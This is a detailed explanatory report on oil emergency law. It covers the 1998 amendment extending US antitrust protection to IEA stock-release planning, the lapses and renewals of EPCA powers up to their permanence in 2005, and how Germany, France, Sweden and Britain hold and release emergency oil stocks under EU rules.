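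In 1995 the IEA's Governing Board agreed that members would consider coordinated stock releases before turning to the oil-sharing system, which had still never operated outside tests. American companies therefore had antitrust protection for helping with oil-sharing but not for helping with stock releases, the response that the IEA preferred and the United States had promoted.

### The amendment of 1998

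In May 1997, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources voted 20 to 0 for a bill that would close the gap. The antitrust defense already covered preparation for oil-sharing, but not preparation for a stock release. The committee's report, *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments* (1997), states both points correctly, but one passage overstates the problem by saying that companies had protection only in a "trigger" situation.

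The House took up a different bill, which lacked the change. On September 29, 1997, the White House's *H.R. 2472* (1997) warned that without the change, American companies could not help the IEA plan or carry out a coordinated release of government stocks, and the IEA would have to curtail important crisis planning. The Clinton administration urged the House to pass the Senate's version, but the House passed its own bill that day. The two chambers then exchanged amendments until May 1998, and the change became law on June 1, almost fourteen years after the Governing Board's decision.

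U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-177* (1998) replaced the term "allocation and information provisions" with a broader one, "international emergency response provisions". The new term covers the old subject matter and adds emergency measures that the Governing Board adopts for coordinated releases of stocks that governments hold or control, and for "complementary actions" by governments in an existing or impending disruption. The act names the 1984 decision as an example, so the term can also cover later Board decisions of the same kind. This makes it more flexible than EPCA's definition of the treaty itself, which is still tied to the 1974 text.

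Congress kept two limits. Companies still cannot use the antitrust defense for allocating oil among countries unless the treaty requires allocation during an international energy supply emergency. The amendment also did not extend the contract defense to stock releases, as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources pointed out.

Companies could not rely on the new law until the Voluntary Agreement, which still used the old terms, was amended. The Energy Department sent amendments to the Justice Department on July 7. The FTC raised no objection on July 21, the State Department wrote in support three days later, and Justice approved the text on July 27. The notice appeared on August 4, and the Attorney General could adopt the changes 20 days later. The process took twelve weeks from enactment, even though nobody opposed it and staff at all four agencies had helped to write the amendments.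 They were working to a deadline because the IEA's industry advisers were due to meet on September 11 to help design a test of coordinated stock releases.

### A request for cargo data

Suppose an American company has twelve tankers at sea during a disruption that has cut IEA members' oil supply by 5 percent. The IEA is planning a stock release and asks for each ship's cargo, position and destination to see which ports will run short.

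Before June 1998, officials could approve the disclosure of such data for a test of oil-sharing, or when a shortage large enough to activate the system seemed close. They could not extend section 252's protection to a plan for a stock release. A company that sent data for such a plan might still have won an antitrust lawsuit, since sending figures to an international agency is not in itself a conspiracy. But it would have had to win under ordinary antitrust law, so a cautious lawyer would have advised against sending the data.

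Under the amended agreement, the request would go as follows:

1. The Secretary of Energy consults the Secretary of State and obtains the agreement of the Attorney General, who consults the FTC. The Secretary then approves that type of data in writing.
2. The company sends the data to the IEA and keeps a copy. It must keep its records of the work for five years.
3. The Energy Department or the IEA combines the figures, so that as far as possible other companies cannot tell whose ships they describe. The Secretary can allow ship-by-ship disclosure only after determining, with the Attorney General's agreement, that the emergency work requires it.
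4. If a competitor sues, the company produces the approval and its records and tries to prove that it stayed within them.

After the 1998 changes, a company still needs written approval before sharing data in a 5 percent supply shortfall, even if the Governing Board has already ordered a stock release. A shortfall of that size does not count as an international energy supply emergency. In such an emergency, participants may send the IEA and each other whatever data the work reasonably requires and tell the government afterwards which types they exchanged.

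Redirecting one of the ships to another country would be riskier still. The table assumes that the company has the necessary approvals.

| What the company does | Before June 1998 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sends cargo data to help plan or test oil-sharing | Antitrust defense | Antitrust defense |
| Sends cargo data to help plan a stock release | No statutory defense | Antitrust defense |
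| Diverts a cargo under an approved plan in a declared oil-sharing emergency | Antitrust and contract defenses | Antitrust and contract defenses |
| Diverts a cargo to another country in a 5 percent disruption | No statutory defense | No statutory defense |

### Safeguards and delay

In 1979 the Justice Department and the FTC together spent about 6,200 professional hours, roughly three full-time jobs, supervising the companies' work with the IEA, at a cost of only about $167,000 including travel. The two agencies reported no harm to competition, but their reports don't show whether this was because the safeguards worked or because the companies never intended to misuse the meetings.

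Foreign governments and companies disliked having American antitrust officials sit in on an international body's meetings, but the 1973–74 oil embargo was a good argument for keeping these monitors. During the embargo, oil companies decided among themselves where to send scarce oil, with no direct government involvement. GAO concluded in 1981 that strict monitoring was far preferable to leaving allocation to the companies.

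The rules on meetings do not seem to delay much business today. On June 8, 2026, the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026) announced sessions for June 17 and 18 with the IEA's current collective action on the agenda. A preparatory meeting of the companies was due two days after the announcement. In March 2025, a Department of Energy (2025) notice was due to appear on the day of the meeting, a delay the department attributed to "unavoidable logistical issues".

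Approvals for confidential data caused more trouble. In the early years, officials granted them for short periods and, except for tests of the sharing system, only when an oil emergency had begun or seemed imminent. They issued some when company representatives were already travelling to the meeting. One approval, issued in November 1978 because of the crisis in Iran, was extended eight times, until June 30, 1980. The Energy and State departments wanted to extend it again, but Justice reviewed the oil market and decided that no emergency existed or was close. The approval lapsed. GAO called this a veto. Justice replied that it had received only an informal request and had asked for evidence that never came. Iraq and Iran went to war in September, and the agencies issued a new approval that month.

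The IEA therefore went without regular data from American companies in the last weeks before a major disruption. The Secretariat had argued that it needed continuous figures to see shortages coming, but an approval that depends on signs of an emergency can interrupt those figures.

The Justice Department kept approvals short because officials find it politically easier to renew one than to revoke one. That concern is strongest when rivals exchange data with each other and much weaker when a company reports to the IEA, which combined the figures before other companies saw them. A standing approval for reports to the IEA, with case-by-case approval for exchanges between companies, would remove most of the delay at little risk to competition. The 1998 agreement puts both under the same approval procedure but sets no maximum period, and since the amendment it allows approvals for planning and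 testing stock releases. The agencies could therefore grant a long approval for reports to the IEA without going back to Congress.

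## Expired and renewed: US oil emergency powers, 1979 to 2005

Congress had given section 252 an expiry date, so until 2005 no approval for the companies' work with the IEA could outlast the section. Congress had also put expiry dates on the powers to sell reserve oil and to order companies to share. According to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 6401*, the original section 531 set all authority under EPCA's title I, which covers the reserve, and title II, which covers the international powers, to end at midnight on June 30, 1985. The companies' antitrust defense was set to expire earlier, on June 30, 1979.

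When a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to pass a law to keep it, instead of its opponents having to pass one to end it. The government therefore has to ask Congress to renew the power, and Congress can change the terms before it agrees. The early expiry date for the antitrust defense suggests that Congress was warier of letting rival oil companies plan together than of letting the government sell its own oil.

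### Eleven laws in six years

The amendment history of section 252 in the U.S. Code gives the date of every renewal.

| New law | Old expiry date | New expiry date | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 1979 | June 30, 1979 | October 31, 1979 | Same day |
| October 31, 1979 | October 31, 1979 | November 30, 1979 | Same day |
| November 30, 1979 | November 30, 1979 | March 15, 1981 | Same day |
| March 13, 1981 | March 15, 1981 | September 30, 1981 | 2 days early |
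| September 30, 1981 | September 30, 1981 | April 1, 1982 | Same day |
| April 1, 1982 | April 1, 1982 | June 1, 1982 | Same day |
| June 1, 1982 | June 1, 1982 | July 1, 1982 | Same day |
| July 19, 1982 | July 1, 1982 | August 1, 1982 | 18 days late |
| August 3, 1982 | August 1, 1982 | December 31, 1983 | 2 days late |
| March 20, 1984 | December 31, 1983 | June 30, 1985 | 80 days late |
| July 2, 1985 | June 30, 1985 | None in section 252; a new clause covered all of title II | 2 days late |

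The late renewals put companies at risk because section 252(g) rules out immunity for anything done after expiration. A company that sent cargo data to the IEA on July 10, 1982, would have done so nine days after its defense expired. It could have argued later that Congress, by replacing the old date, had kept the section in force all along. But the notes in the U.S. Code mention no clause backdating any of the renewals, so the company would have needed a judge to accept that argument.

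Some of this brinkmanship improved the law. Short extensions allowed time to bargain, and Congress attached its changes to the longer ones. In 1979 it passed two short extensions, then a longer one that gave its committees access to meeting transcripts within 14 days and ordered a report on how well officials were supervising the companies. In 1982 it passed three short extensions before an August law that limited compulsory oil-sharing to shortages large enough to activate the treaty's system. The 1985 law gave Congress time to reject new plans that protected companies' changes to their own schedules.

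The 1985 law also let the authority for energy conservation plans lapse. According to the U.S. Code, the law added a section stating that this authority had ended on June 30, two days before the law passed. Congress repealed the conservation-plan provisions in 2000, after they had been without force for fifteen years.

After 1985, titles I and II each had an expiry clause. Congress amended both in March, August and September 1990, and the August law came eight days after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

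### Eight months without authority, 1997–98

On September 29, 1997, one day before both titles were due to expire, the House debated renewing them for one year. In the Congressional Record's *Extending Certain Programs Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, Representative Mike Crapo of Idaho explained that the term was short because the Appropriations Committee kept treating the reserve as a source of revenue. Congress had authorized three sales in less than three years and was considering a fourth. Members of the Commerce Committee opposed the sales and wanted to review the reserve every year until the sales stopped.

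Letting EPCA expire was a poor way to stop oil sales that Congress ordered to raise money. Those sales rest on the spending laws that order them, so expiry would disable emergency sales without necessarily stopping the budget sales.

The House passed its bill, but the two chambers did not agree on a final text until May 1998, and the powers appear to have lapsed in the meantime. The U.S. Code lists no amendments to the expiry clauses of title I or title II between October 14, 1996, and June 1, 1998. A spending law could have temporarily extended the powers without amending either clause, but the Code's notes include no such extension.

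For eight months, under the text of the statute, the President could not sell reserve oil or order companies to share oil. Companies also had no antitrust defense, even for the oil-sharing work that section 252 had covered since 1975.

### How heating oil and small wells held up renewal in 2000

The powers expired again on March 31, 2000. Congress had set that date the previous October to leave time for H.R. 2884, a bill to renew them until September 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2002) describes what happened to the bill.

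The House passed the renewal bill on April 12 by 416 votes to 8, twelve days after the powers had ended. Almost no one opposed renewal, but the bill also contained two other provisions. Representative Joe Barton of Texas had added one that would let the Energy Department buy oil from marginal wells, which produce only a few barrels a day, at $15 a barrel if the national average price fell below that level. The other would create a reserve of 2 million barrels of heating oil for the Northeast.

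Opposition to these additions led to a hold in the Senate, meaning that a senator objected to taking up the bill. Supporters would then need 60 votes just to start debate.

In June the House Appropriations Committee tried a different route, attaching a simple extension until September 2001 to the annual energy and water spending bill. A week later the full House lengthened the extension and added the heating-oil and marginal-well provisions, which had caused the trouble in the Senate. House and Senate negotiators removed the whole package from the bill, as a member complained in the Congressional Record's *National Energy Policy in America* (2000).

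A third dispute followed over an amendment by Senator Frank Murkowski of Alaska to continue a pilot programme under which the Interior Department took royalties from federal leases in oil instead of cash. Senator Barbara Boxer of California thought this could undermine a new rule on oil royalties, and she delayed the bill until Murkowski dropped the amendment, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2000). The Senate passed the bill on October 19, the House agreed to the Senate's version five days later, and President Clinton signed it on November 9.

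The heating-oil reserve and the marginal-well option both became law. The option applied only when crude was below $15 a barrel, and the price had passed $37 that September, so Congress could easily have left it for a later bill.

### Thirty million barrels lent during the lapse

The government kept using the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR) anyway. Clinton approved two exchanges in June. In July he ordered the Energy Department to set up the heating-oil reserve that Congress was still debating, and the department acquired the oil by trading crude from the SPR.

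The largest exchange followed in September. According to *Remarks on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 2000), heating-oil stocks were more than 20 percent lower than a year earlier, and more than 60 percent lower in New England. On September 22 Clinton directed the department to exchange 30 million barrels over 30 days. Two of the first winning bidders could not produce letters of credit, so the department had to reoffer 7 million barrels.

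By October 24 companies had promised to return 31.36 million barrels in 2001, including a premium of about 4.5 percent, the Congressional Research Service reported the following January. The total due had risen to 33.54 million barrels by May 2002, and companies still owed some of the oil in April 2003 (Congressional Research Service 2003).

The exchange was controversial inside the administration as well as in Congress. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers had warned Clinton in a memo that it would be a "major and substantial policy mistake". Barton read the memo out at a hearing on September 28, which is printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Ongoing Energy Concerns for the American Consumer* (2001). After Clinton made his decision, the U.S. Treasury defended the exchange, partly because it would leave the reserve larger the next autumn.

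Under Secretary of Energy Ernest Moniz said at the same hearing that an exchange was a lawful way to acquire oil and needed no emergency finding by the President. That answered one legal objection, but the section that permits exchanges is in title I, and all authority under title I had expired in March.

### Could an appropriation keep the powers alive?

The Energy Department's lawyers argued that the reserve could continue to operate whether or not EPCA's powers had lapsed. Congress had voted money to run it for the year, which in their view showed that Congress wanted it to continue regardless. They treated the pending bills to fund and renew the reserve as further evidence.

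The argument is convincing for upkeep, because Congress could hardly have paid for the caverns, pumps and staff while leaving officials without the power to guard the oil.

There is also some support for applying it to releases. A November 1999 spending law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, let the Secretary move money from other accounts to carry out drawdowns and sales "initiated under section 161". Congress had therefore provided for the cost of releasing oil as well as storing it. But the money was tied to section 161, which expired four months later.

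The structure of EPCA is a more serious problem for the department. One clause authorized spending on the reserve and a separate clause ended the government's powers over it, and the House's 1997 bill had to change both. If only the spending clause had expired, a new appropriation alone would have filled the gap. But the other clause ended "all authority" under title I. The reserve needed money every year, so if annual funding were enough to preserve those powers, that clause would have had almost no effect.

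The pending bills don't help much either. A bill to renew a power suggests that its sponsors thought the power had ended or was about to. On October 4, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson was also urging Congress to renew the law, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Richardson defends energy policy, SPR decision* (2000).

An appropriation also leaves open how much oil officials may release and on what conditions. Barton said the department's staff had told him they could announce an exchange like this one every week. An appropriation to operate a reserve is weak authority for exchanges that frequent. The argument from appropriations is stronger for the heating-oil reserve, at least from October 2000, when Congress set aside $8 million for it.

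*Republicans challenge legality of SPR drawdown* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000) reported that Barton had considered a lawsuit that could have tested the theory, but had dropped the idea by September 28. In his opening statement that day, Barton relied mainly on EPCA's requirement of a severe supply interruption, as though the act were still in force. Representative Edward Markey, who supported the exchange, pointed out that the authorization had expired and blamed the Republicans for the lapse. Three weeks later, at a second hearing before the House Committee on Commerce, Representative Rick Boucher called the department's authority a matter "about which lawyers differ".

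### Why the argument could not protect the companies

The department's argument, even if it was right about the reserve, could not reasonably have covered the antitrust defense. The defense does not depend on funding, and the money Congress voted was for the reserve under title I. The defense was in title II, which had its own expiry clause, and section 252(g) also rules out immunity after expiration. A company sued for triple damages would have needed a judge to set all this aside, and the Energy Department lawyers' opinion would not have bound the judge.

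The section 251 power to order companies to share oil had also expired with title II. A refiner that refused to give up a cargo could have argued that no statute in force required it to do so.

The United States remained bound by the IEP Agreement throughout. Had the IEA activated oil-sharing in the summer of 2000, the President could have lent government oil on a disputed legal theory. But he would have had no secure power to direct a company's cargo to an ally, and could not have offered antitrust protection to a company that volunteered to send one.

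### Whether emergency powers should expire

The best argument for expiry dates is that Congress used them to obtain access to transcripts and tighter conditions on oil-sharing from administrations that needed a renewal. Congress could have passed the same changes without a deadline, but emergency powers attract little attention between emergencies, and officials who hold a permanent power have no reason to reopen its terms.

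However, legislators have an incentive to add other measures to a renewal bill because it has to pass. In 2000 nearly everyone in the House supported the emergency powers, yet disputes over heating oil, small wells and royalties kept the powers out of force for more than seven months. Delay is most likely when oil is plentiful and renewal seems unimportant, but Congress cannot know when the next shortage will start. Based only on the dates of expiry and renewal, the antitrust defense was out of force for a total of more than 18 months between 1979 and 2000.

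These lapses did little visible harm, mainly because none coincided with a shortage large enough to activate oil-sharing. That was luck, since in August 1990 Congress was still renewing the powers after Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

A legislature can get much of the benefit at less risk by putting a time limit on each use of a power instead of on the power itself. EPCA does this with its twelve-month limit on sharing rules and its 90-day limit on emergency determinations. Under these limits, officials must justify continued use during an emergency, when the facts are fresh, and the power remains available for the next one. An unused power would never be reviewed this way, so such a law would also need a scheduled review, with the power staying in force if the review runs late.

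### Permanent since August 2005

Congress moved slowly towards permanent authority. The Senate voted to make authority for the reserve permanent in April 2002, and the House did the same in April 2003, each time as part of a much larger energy bill. Meanwhile, a law of February 2003 extended both titles to September 30, 2008. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, signed on August 8, repealed both expiry clauses three years before they would have taken effect.

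The table gives the position in the official compilation of the act, U.S. Congress' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, and in the U.S. Code.

| Part of EPCA | Present status |
|---|---|
| Exchanges and sales of reserve oil, sections 160 and 161 | In force, no expiry date |
| Marginal-well purchases, section 169 | In force, no expiry date |
| Northeast heating-oil reserve, sections 181 to 185 | In force, no expiry date |
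| Compulsory oil-sharing, section 251 | In force, no expiry date |
| Antitrust and contract defenses, section 252 | In force, no expiry date |
| Data for the IEA, section 254 | In force, no expiry date |
| Conservation and rationing plans, sections 201 to 204 | Expired in the 1980s, repealed in 2000 |
| Export restrictions, section 103 | Repealed in 2015 |

The compilation's table of contents still lists a section called "Expiration". The entry has no legal effect because Congress repealed that section in 2005, but it did not correct the table.

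Since 2005 Congress has had no deadline for reviewing these powers, although it has changed the rules for the reserve several times. The government has meanwhile used the reserve much more. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) reports that more than 500 million barrels have been released since 1985, and that more than half of the oil released through 2025 was for emergencies. GAO calls on Congress and the Energy Department to agree on a unified plan for the reserve.

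## European oil stocks laws and the agencies that hold the stocks, 1968 to today

European governments more often started by making oil companies hold emergency stocks at their own expense, whereas the United States keeps its emergency oil in government-owned caverns. Germany and France later moved most of the companies' emergency oil to specialised bodies. Germany did so partly because the burden fell unevenly on competitors, and France did so because the companies' stocks had fallen short. In both countries a ministry can now release the oil by order, normally without a vote in parliament.

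### From the first directive to the 2009 overhaul

A European directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own laws. The Council of the European Communities' first directive on oil stocks, *Council Directive 68/414/EEC* (1968), required members of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, to keep stocks equal to 65 days' consumption. The Council's companion measure, *Council Decision of 20 December 1968* (1968), dealt with agreements between governments about those stocks.

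In December 1972 the Council raised the minimum to 90 days. The pattern of Western Europe's oil supplies had changed, and ministers wanted enough oil to make up for a break in some supply lines.

The Council adopted the next directive on July 24, 1973, less than three months before the oil embargo. The directive was meant to reduce the economic damage of a supply cut, and it set up a consultative body through which governments could coordinate their measures.

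Later changes were smaller. A 1998 proposal, EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)221*, expressed the minimum stock as 90 days' consumption of each listed category of product. The Council of the European Union amended the old directive that December and gave member states until the end of 1999 to adjust their laws. In 2006 it codified the accumulated rules in *Council Directive 2006/67/EC*.

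*Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009) replaced the earlier rules and is still in force, with amendments. It addressed two problems. EU law measured stocks against consumption while the IEP Agreement measured them against net imports, so a country in both systems had two different targets. The Council of the European Union also wanted more certainty that governments could get the oil in a crisis, since much of it belonged to companies that might go bankrupt or have creditors with claims on it. States had until the end of 2012 to carry out the new rules.

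### How much oil, and how accessible

Article 3 requires each state to ensure stocks of at least 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater. A country that consumes 1.1 million barrels a day and imports 1 million must have 90 million barrels, because 61 days of its consumption is only 67.1 million. A country with the same consumption but large oilfields might import only 200,000 barrels a day. Ninety days of those imports is just 18 million barrels, so it must have the 67.1 million based on consumption.

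When a state counts its stocks toward its obligation, it must deduct 4 percent from crude oil, to allow for the naphtha that refining yields, and then 10 percent from the total. The first country in the example would therefore need about 104 million barrels of crude to meet a 90-million-barrel obligation.

The amount of oil that states must hold changes with each year's import figures. Under the original directive, states could use data from the year before last until the end of March. The 2020 consolidated text from the Council of the European Union extends this to the end of June.

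Under Article 5, the oil must be available and physically accessible at all times. "Physically accessible" means that the state has arranged the oil's location and transport so that it can reach users in time to help. Officials must be able to identify and check the emergency oil even when it shares a tank with a company's commercial stock. States keep a register of the location, quantity and owner of each stock. They cannot count oil as emergency stock if it belongs to a bankrupt company or a court has seized it.

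States may keep stocks in each other's territory. If Luxembourg stored diesel in Belgium, the Belgian government might want to keep it during a shortage. Article 5 forbids a host state from keeping another state's stocks once there is reason to use the directive's emergency procedures.

### Who may hold the oil for a state

A central stockholding entity is a non-profit body that a member state sets up to acquire, keep and sell emergency oil. A state may have one such entity or none. It can instead require companies to hold the stocks, or combine the two approaches.

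Companies that must hold oil stocks have a right to delegate part of that obligation by paying someone else to hold the oil. Subject to various approvals, they can use the state's own stockholding entity, a foreign one or another company. Since the end of 2017, states have had to let companies delegate at least 30 percent of their obligation. The stockholding entity may not charge them more than the full cost of the service. These rules particularly protect small importers, which may own no spare tanks and would otherwise depend on larger competitors for storage.

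A state can also compel companies to delegate their stockholding obligations to its stockholding entity. But under Article 11, delegation never relieves the state of its own duty. If a company in another country fails to keep the oil it promised, the state that relied on it is still short of the stocks it must hold.

The directive most firmly protects "specific stocks", which are refined products that the state or its stockholding entity owns. Creditors can never seize them. States can choose whether to hold them, but a state with less than 30 days' worth must keep at least a third of its total obligation as refined products and report every year on how it would control the oil in a crisis.

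### What a state may do after an IEA decision

Article 20 requires every state to have contingency plans for a major supply disruption, and procedures for releasing stocks and restricting consumption if one occurs. The restrictions can include reserving fuel for priority users.

When the IEA's Governing Board decides on a release, the states concerned may use their emergency stocks at once to meet their obligations under the decision, even if this takes the stocks below the EU minimum. They do not need the European Commission's permission, but they must notify it immediately. The Commission can then recommend that other states, including EU members outside the IEA, release stocks. Afterwards it sets a reasonable period for refilling them.

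This applies to any release decision of the Governing Board that is in force, even below the treaty's 7 percent threshold.

Under Article 20 of the directive, states "may" use their stocks, and only the preamble adds that they should do so to the extent the IEA decision provides. Article 20 also gives ministers no power over companies, so a minister needs authority under national law to give a tank owner orders.

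Without an IEA decision, the process is slower. The Commission consults a group of national representatives, within four days if a state asks, and then determines whether a major disruption has occurred. If it has, the Commission authorises the release of the amounts the states concerned have offered. In a particularly urgent case or a local crisis, a state can release what it immediately needs without going through this process, but according to the preamble, a rise in oil prices does not qualify.

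### Germany's stockholding association

Germany has required emergency stocks since 1966. At first, refiners and importers had to store the oil without payment, which was hardest on importers with no ties to a refinery. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über Mindestvorräte an Erdölerzeugnissen* (1973), a government bill, proposed a hardship rule for these importers.

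It did not settle the problem. In 1978 the Bundesregierung (federal government) presented another bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (1978), to remove the distortion of competition between refiners and their dependent importers on one side and independent importers on the other. The Erdölbevorratungsverband's *Mineralölpflichtbevorratung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026) recounts that there were also doubts about whether the constitution allowed the state to make companies store oil without payment.

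In response, parliament created the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), or petroleum stockholding association, a public corporation. Companies could offer it their compulsory stocks and the associated storage, which it took over on December 1, 1978. These stocks covered only 85 percent of what EBV needed, and it had to buy the rest on the open market in 1979, the year of the Iranian crisis. Refiners kept a smaller obligation of their own until 1998. EBV's obligation rose from 65 days of stocks to 80 in 1987 and to 90 in 1998.

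EBV owns most of the oil, which amounted to about 19.7 million tonnes of crude equivalent at the end of 2025. The current statute, the Bundestag's *Gesetz über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (2012), allows companies to hold up to 10 percent of the obligation on EBV's behalf.

Anyone who makes or imports at least 25 tonnes a year of petrol, diesel, light heating oil or jet fuel in Germany must join EBV, the country's oil stockholding agency, and pay it a levy. The levy is €3.56 a tonne, or about 0.3 cents a litre, and companies pass it on to their customers. It covers EBV's running costs of roughly €300 million a year. EBV borrowed to buy the oil and owed about €2.1 billion at the end of 2025. It receives no public subsidy or direct state guarantee, although the federal government would take over any remaining debts if parliament dissolved EBV.

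To release stocks, Germany's economy ministry issues a regulation that temporarily allows EBV to hold less than the statute requires. An IEA release decision is enough to justify the regulation, even without a finding of a shortage in Germany. Other grounds include a threatened domestic disruption, solidarity with another EU or IEA country, and a local crisis. The ministry must revoke the regulation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

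The Bundestag, the elected chamber of Germany's parliament, does not vote on a release of oil stocks. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, must consent only if the release lasts more than six months.

Germany needed only three short clauses to contribute to the collective action of March 2026, in the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2026). The first lets EBV hold 400,000 tonnes less crude, 150,000 tonnes less diesel and 50,000 tonnes less jet fuel than the statute requires. The other two deal with dates. Economy minister Katherina Reiche signed the regulation on March 17, and it took effect two days later. It was due to expire on August 31, within the six-month limit. The ministry had used the same paragraph of the statute for its *Fünfte Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten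 des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2022) after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The regulation makes oil available but does not require anyone to buy it. EBV offers it first to its members, in proportion to what they contribute to its costs, and must sell at market prices. If the members do not want all of it, EBV can offer the rest in a second round or by tender. When essential supplies are at risk, the ministry can also empower a federal agency to make EBV serve particular customers.

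EBV has also used the procedure for domestic supply problems. In 2018, it released stocks because of low water on the Rhine, without an IEA decision.

### France's committee and stock company

France has required oil companies to hold stocks since 1925. In 1988 the 90-day obligation was a heavy financial burden, especially for new fuel distributors with little storage, and for several months the industry's stocks fell short of it. At the industry ministry's prompting, distributors founded a joint company, Sagess, to own stocks for all of them. A public-interest committee, the CPSSP, followed in 1993 and is now the intermediary between the distributors and Sagess.

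François Boussagol, the head of Sagess, explained the arrangement to two parliamentary committees on April 8, 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 72*, 2026). Each distributor must cover 29.5 percent of the fuel it put on the market in the previous year, or about 108 days' worth. It can choose to delegate either 56 or 90 percent of this obligation to the oil stocks committee. A distributor that sold 1 million tonnes must cover 295,000 tonnes. If it delegates 90 percent, the committee covers 265,500 tonnes and the distributor holds the other 29,500.

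The committee gets most of its stocks from Sagess and pays other owners in France and elsewhere in Europe to reserve more. Sagess holds 78 percent of French strategic stocks. About 40 distributors, including oil companies and supermarket groups, own it. It borrows on the bond market without a state guarantee and rents storage space at about 80 sites. Its costs are around €500 million a year, and three quarters of that is for storage. It bills the committee for these costs without adding a margin, and the committee bills the distributors.

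Sagess cannot decide to release oil. Only the energy ministry's directorate for energy and climate can order that, and the order normally requires a loan:

1. A distributor short of fuel asks for a stated volume.
2. The directorate approves the request and orders Sagess to supply it.
3. Sagess makes the fuel available, sometimes within 24 hours, for a small fee.
4. The distributor returns the same volume within a month, unless the state grants an extension, which it can renew month by month.

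Outright sales are rarer. The tax code, which French Business Law publishes in translation, permits them only on the minister's order or at the committee's request, and never below the average price Sagess paid.

This procedure works better for supplying a distributor with an empty depot than for fulfilling a pledge to add oil to the world market. France promised the IEA 14.5 million barrels in March 2026, according to IFPEN (2026). But loans depend on distributors asking for them, and Boussagol said four weeks later that requests had so far been marginal.

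Parliament has no vote on releases. The finance committee questioned the minister, Roland Lescure, about strategic stocks on March 24, after governments had agreed on the collective action. It found his answers so vague that it summoned Sagess.

Several deputies at the hearing asked whether oil companies were making money from the reserve. Boussagol replied that Sagess lends volume for volume, so it does not profit when prices rise in a crisis. That holds for loans, but Sagess also sells oil when a depot closes or demand shifts from diesel to petrol, and it calculates the profit on those sales against what it originally paid.

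Suppose it sells diesel for €600,000 that cost €400,000 years ago, and buys a replacement for €620,000. It records a €200,000 profit, which the law generally requires it to pay to its shareholders. It must then borrow another €220,000 to hold the same amount of fuel. The interest is included in the fees that distributors pay and can pass on to motorists. The finance director defended the rule because the state can tax the dividends, but the deputies had reason to object to motorists paying the interest.

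Control of the committee is also in dispute. Saint-Pasteur, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°DN126*, asked the government for a report on the system's independence. They pointed out that trade organisations supply nine of the 13 board members, although a government commissioner can veto decisions that affect the committee's financial balance. Because the state decides whether to release the stocks, industry influence over routine management matters less in an emergency than it does for what the stocks cost and where they are held.

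### Company obligations in Sweden and Britain

Sweden has kept the older model. The Swedish Energy Agency's *Emergency oil stocks* explains that industry must hold the stocks itself so that the products stay fresh and can reach the market quickly. Companies own the oil and pay to keep it. Sweden has no equivalent of EBV to buy oil with borrowed money and spread the cost through a uniform levy.

The Swedish parliament divided the legal powers among standby and stockholding laws. The IEA's *Sweden's legislation on oil security* lists a 1975 Oil Crisis Act that helps Sweden comply with the IEP Agreement, a 1978 Rationing Act for emergencies in general, and a 2012 stockpiling act.

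A government can use company stocks either by lowering the compulsory minimum or by instructing companies to release oil (Elliott 2025, an IEA presentation). Lowering the minimum is quick and doesn't interfere with property rights, but a company that must now hold 70,000 tonnes instead of 80,000 may keep the extra 10,000 if it expects prices to rise. An instruction removes that choice and gives the company more reason to go to court.

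| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the oil | Mostly EBV | Mostly Sagess, the rest distributors and other companies | Companies |
| Who pays first | Fuel producers and importers, by levy | Distributors, by fees and the cost of their own stocks | Companies with an obligation |
| Who authorises release | Economy minister, by regulation | Energy and climate directorate, by order to Sagess | Government |
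| Parliament's part | Bundesrat consent beyond six months | No vote on a release | Passed the standing laws |

Britain, now outside the EU, also relies on companies to hold its stocks. It had about 38 million barrels of crude and 30 million of refined products in late February 2026, according to The Financial Express' *How much oil do G7 countries hold in emergency reserves*. In July 2025, about 15 percent of the stocks were either held in Britain to meet other countries' obligations or held abroad under "tickets", options to buy foreign oil in a crisis. Tickets are cheaper than filling new tanks, but they work only if the host government lets the oil leave. The EU's ban on obstructing such transfers protects only stocks held for member states, so Britain has to get separate assurances from host governments.

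Requiring companies to hold stocks needs no new public body and keeps the oil inside a working supply chain. But the state then relies on firms to tie up money in oil they would rather sell, and France's shortfall of 1988 shows that this arrangement can fail even without an oil crisis. When an agency already owns the stock, a minister does not have to take oil from an unwilling company, which is probably why the German release order can be so short.

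### Companies' challenges to the burden

Governments have usually defended these burdens by arguing that oil supply is a matter of public security. Huhta's *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law* traces the argument in EU law to the 1984 *Campus Oil* case. Ireland had required importers to buy part of their fuel from a state-owned refinery, and the importers objected that this restricted trade between member states. The Court of Justice accepted that public security could justify such a rule, within limits.

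Two Bulgarian companies, Trade Express-L and the cement maker Devnia Tsiment, challenged orders from the state reserve agency to create emergency stocks. Both had imported energy products, but the agency ordered them to stock a different category of products, unrelated to their business. The administrative court in Varna, which heard the challenges, asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this.

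The companies had a reasonable argument. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, and making an importer buy and store a fuel it never uses limits both rights. The Court also confirmed that the directive does not require a state to stock every type of fuel, so Bulgaria could have designed its rules differently.

On April 30, 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless ruled largely in Bulgaria's favor in *„Trade Express-L” i in* (2024). A state may require a company to hold stocks of one category of product because it imported another, even if the company has no use for the product it must hold and the cost is considerable, provided the obligation is proportionate.

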